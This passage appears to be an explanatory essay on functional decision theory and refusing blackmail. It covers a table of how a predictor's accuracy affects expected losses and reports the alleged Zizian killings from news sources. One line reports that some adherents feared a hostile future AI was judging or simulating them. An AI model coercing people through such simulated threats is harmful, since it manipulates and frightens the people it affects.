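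The author argues that refusing makes sense only to someone who thinks of herself as a single agent spread across many possible worlds. In the comments, the author describes what reportedly happens to people who take this idea to heart. They feel bound by choices they believe they have already made outside time, and lose the sense that they can decide anything. Some fear that a future AI is judging them inside a simulation. Some do dangerous things that they see as equivalent to refusing blackmail.

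The argument is overstated as an account of FDT, because a deadlier threat makes a follower more willing to pay. If she values her life at $10 million, she pays the $1,000 if at least one refuser in 10,000 would receive the curse. She also doesn't have to believe that other worlds exist, since, as one commenter pointed out, they are only a way of picturing probabilities. The author's remedy is for people to love themselves enough that setting themselves up to die feels cruel, which in FDT's terms means counting the damage in full.

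Several readers asked who had died and how anyone could know that FDT was responsible, when other things may have been going badly wrong in those people's lives. The author named nobody publicly but offered to share documents in private. They weren't certain that FDT was the only cause, but maintained that it had made the outcomes more severe and that the same pattern had appeared in every case. The claim remains unproven, because a public post without cases can't show whether the ideas made people's distress worse or attracted people who were already in distress.

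Another commenter thought that the people described had misapplied the theory. Its inventors wanted an agent to have the benefits of commitment without giving up its options, but these people had acted as if they had none left. A person who fears that a hostile AI is simulating her should also behave as she would without that fear, because reacting would only invite such threats. He blamed the tragedies on the effect of emotionally powerful ideas on people who were already unstable. This may be right, but the post's author was worried about what happens when people try to live by FDT, and a theory that is easy to misapply can hurt them even if it is correct.

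Other participants suspected that people had come to treat perfect predictors as normal after spending so long on thought experiments. One noted that in real life you might meet someone who predicts you with 55% or 90% accuracy, but never someone who is always right. The table shows how much accuracy matters, assuming that the other party predicts both kinds of people equally well.

| Accuracy | Chance of death if you would stand still | Chance of death if you would run | Average loss if you would refuse the mechanical blackmailer | Average loss if you would pay her |
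|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 41% | $450,000 | $550 |
| 90% | 10% | 68% | $100,000 | $900 |
| 99% | 1% | 74% | $10,000 | $990 |
| 99.95% | 0.05% | 75% | $500 | $1,000 |

At 90% accuracy, the captive should stand still and the blackmail victim should pay. Someone who concluded from the bear case that one should never give in would do very badly against the blackmailer.

There is also an ordinary reason to refuse, which one commenter called boring. A blackmailer who gets her money once has every reason to ask for more. This reason applies under any decision theory and doesn't require the blackmailer to predict anything. The post's author replied that one can stipulate a curse that works only once. That is true, but it makes the story less like most real blackmail.

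### The Zizian cases

Authorities have described the blogger Ziz LaSota as the apparent leader of an "extremist group", according to The Independent's *Members of Zizians group attend hearing ahead of Maryland trespassing trial*. Outsiders call the group the Zizians, a name its members don't use, and link it to six deaths in the United States since 2022.

| Event | What the authorities allege | Stage of the case |
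|---|---|---|
| November 2022: attack on Curtis Lind, a landlord in California | Members of the group attacked Lind, who shot one of them dead | Two defendants charged with murder over their companion's death, with a trial due to start in January 2027 |
| December 2022: shooting of a married couple in Pennsylvania | Their daughter, a member of the group, killed them | Murder charges filed in June 2026 |
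| 17 January 2025: fatal stabbing of Lind | An associate of the group killed him to stop him from testifying | Defendant awaiting trial as of February 2026 |
| 20 January 2025: shootout in Vermont that killed Border Patrol agent David Maland and a member of the group | Teresa Youngblut, the dead member's companion, opened fire during a traffic stop | Youngblut has pleaded not guilty and could face the death penalty |

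In February 2026, seven members were in jail in three states and none of their cases had gone to trial, according to The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. LaSota and two others faced gun, drug and trespassing charges in Maryland, where the court had postponed their trial from February to June. LaSota also faced a federal charge of being an armed fugitive. None of the charges The Independent listed against her was for a killing.

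The Vermont case was still far from a verdict in the autumn. Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, reports that on 28 September the judge held the first hearing in more than a year. The two sides were still exchanging evidence, and she said she would supervise the exchange from then on. She set the next hearing for 23 November.

The two sides also dispute how the shooting came about, according to NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026). Law enforcement officers said they stopped the car for an immigration inspection, because a database wrongly listed the companion's visa as expired, and that Youngblut fired "without warning". Her lawyer says the agents already knew the visa was valid. According to his filing, more than half an hour after stopping the car, they decided to remove the pair by force, and the shooting began after that.

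Published accounts say the group's members believed timeless decision theory required them to resolutely oppose whatever they saw as wrong, including blackmail. These accounts don't show that the belief caused any of the deaths. The Independent reports that beliefs about veganism, gender identity and artificial intelligence brought the members together. The alleged motive for Lind's killing was to silence a witness, and people have killed for that reason without any theory of rational choice.

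Ordinary conduct can easily look like an application of the theory. On her way into court in January 2026, LaSota accused prosecutors of pressuring the three defendants to commit perjury by accepting plea deals. Plea bargains are a standard example in arguments about whether to refuse blackmail, but defendants who have never heard of FDT object to them too. The person accused of killing Lind dictated to reporters a statement addressed to Yudkowsky, describing themselves as a former follower of his. Yudkowsky refused to read it, saying, "Audience should not be a reward for crime." His refusal follows the same logic as refusing a threat, but most newspaper editors would recognise that logic too.

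### Why the policy is hard for people

A program can show others its code, but people have to judge their own commitments by how sincere they feel. Suppose 1,000 captives shout the same vow to the emperor and 100 of them would keep it. With 99% accuracy, he releases the bear on 891 who would run and on one who would stand still. All 892 may feel sincere, but 891 of them have misjudged themselves, so the vow doesn't protect them. If the emperor predicts as well as the story says, a captive who sees the cage open has excellent evidence that she is about to run.

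Someone who does know how she would respond to a threat still needs other people to predict it correctly. Many demands come from people who have never met her, or from an office that sends everyone the same letter. She could tell them that she never gives in, but anyone hoping to avoid a demand could say the same. A history of refusals is more convincing, but it influences only people who have heard about it, and it would influence them whatever decision theory she followed.

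People also misjudge what counts as a threat, often because they don't know why the other party is acting. Ziz based her election story on a headline about a candidate, and she says she hadn't opened the article or checked the claim. That does no harm in a hypothetical, but a voter who acted on such a headline could refuse a threat that nobody had made and help elect the candidate she feared.
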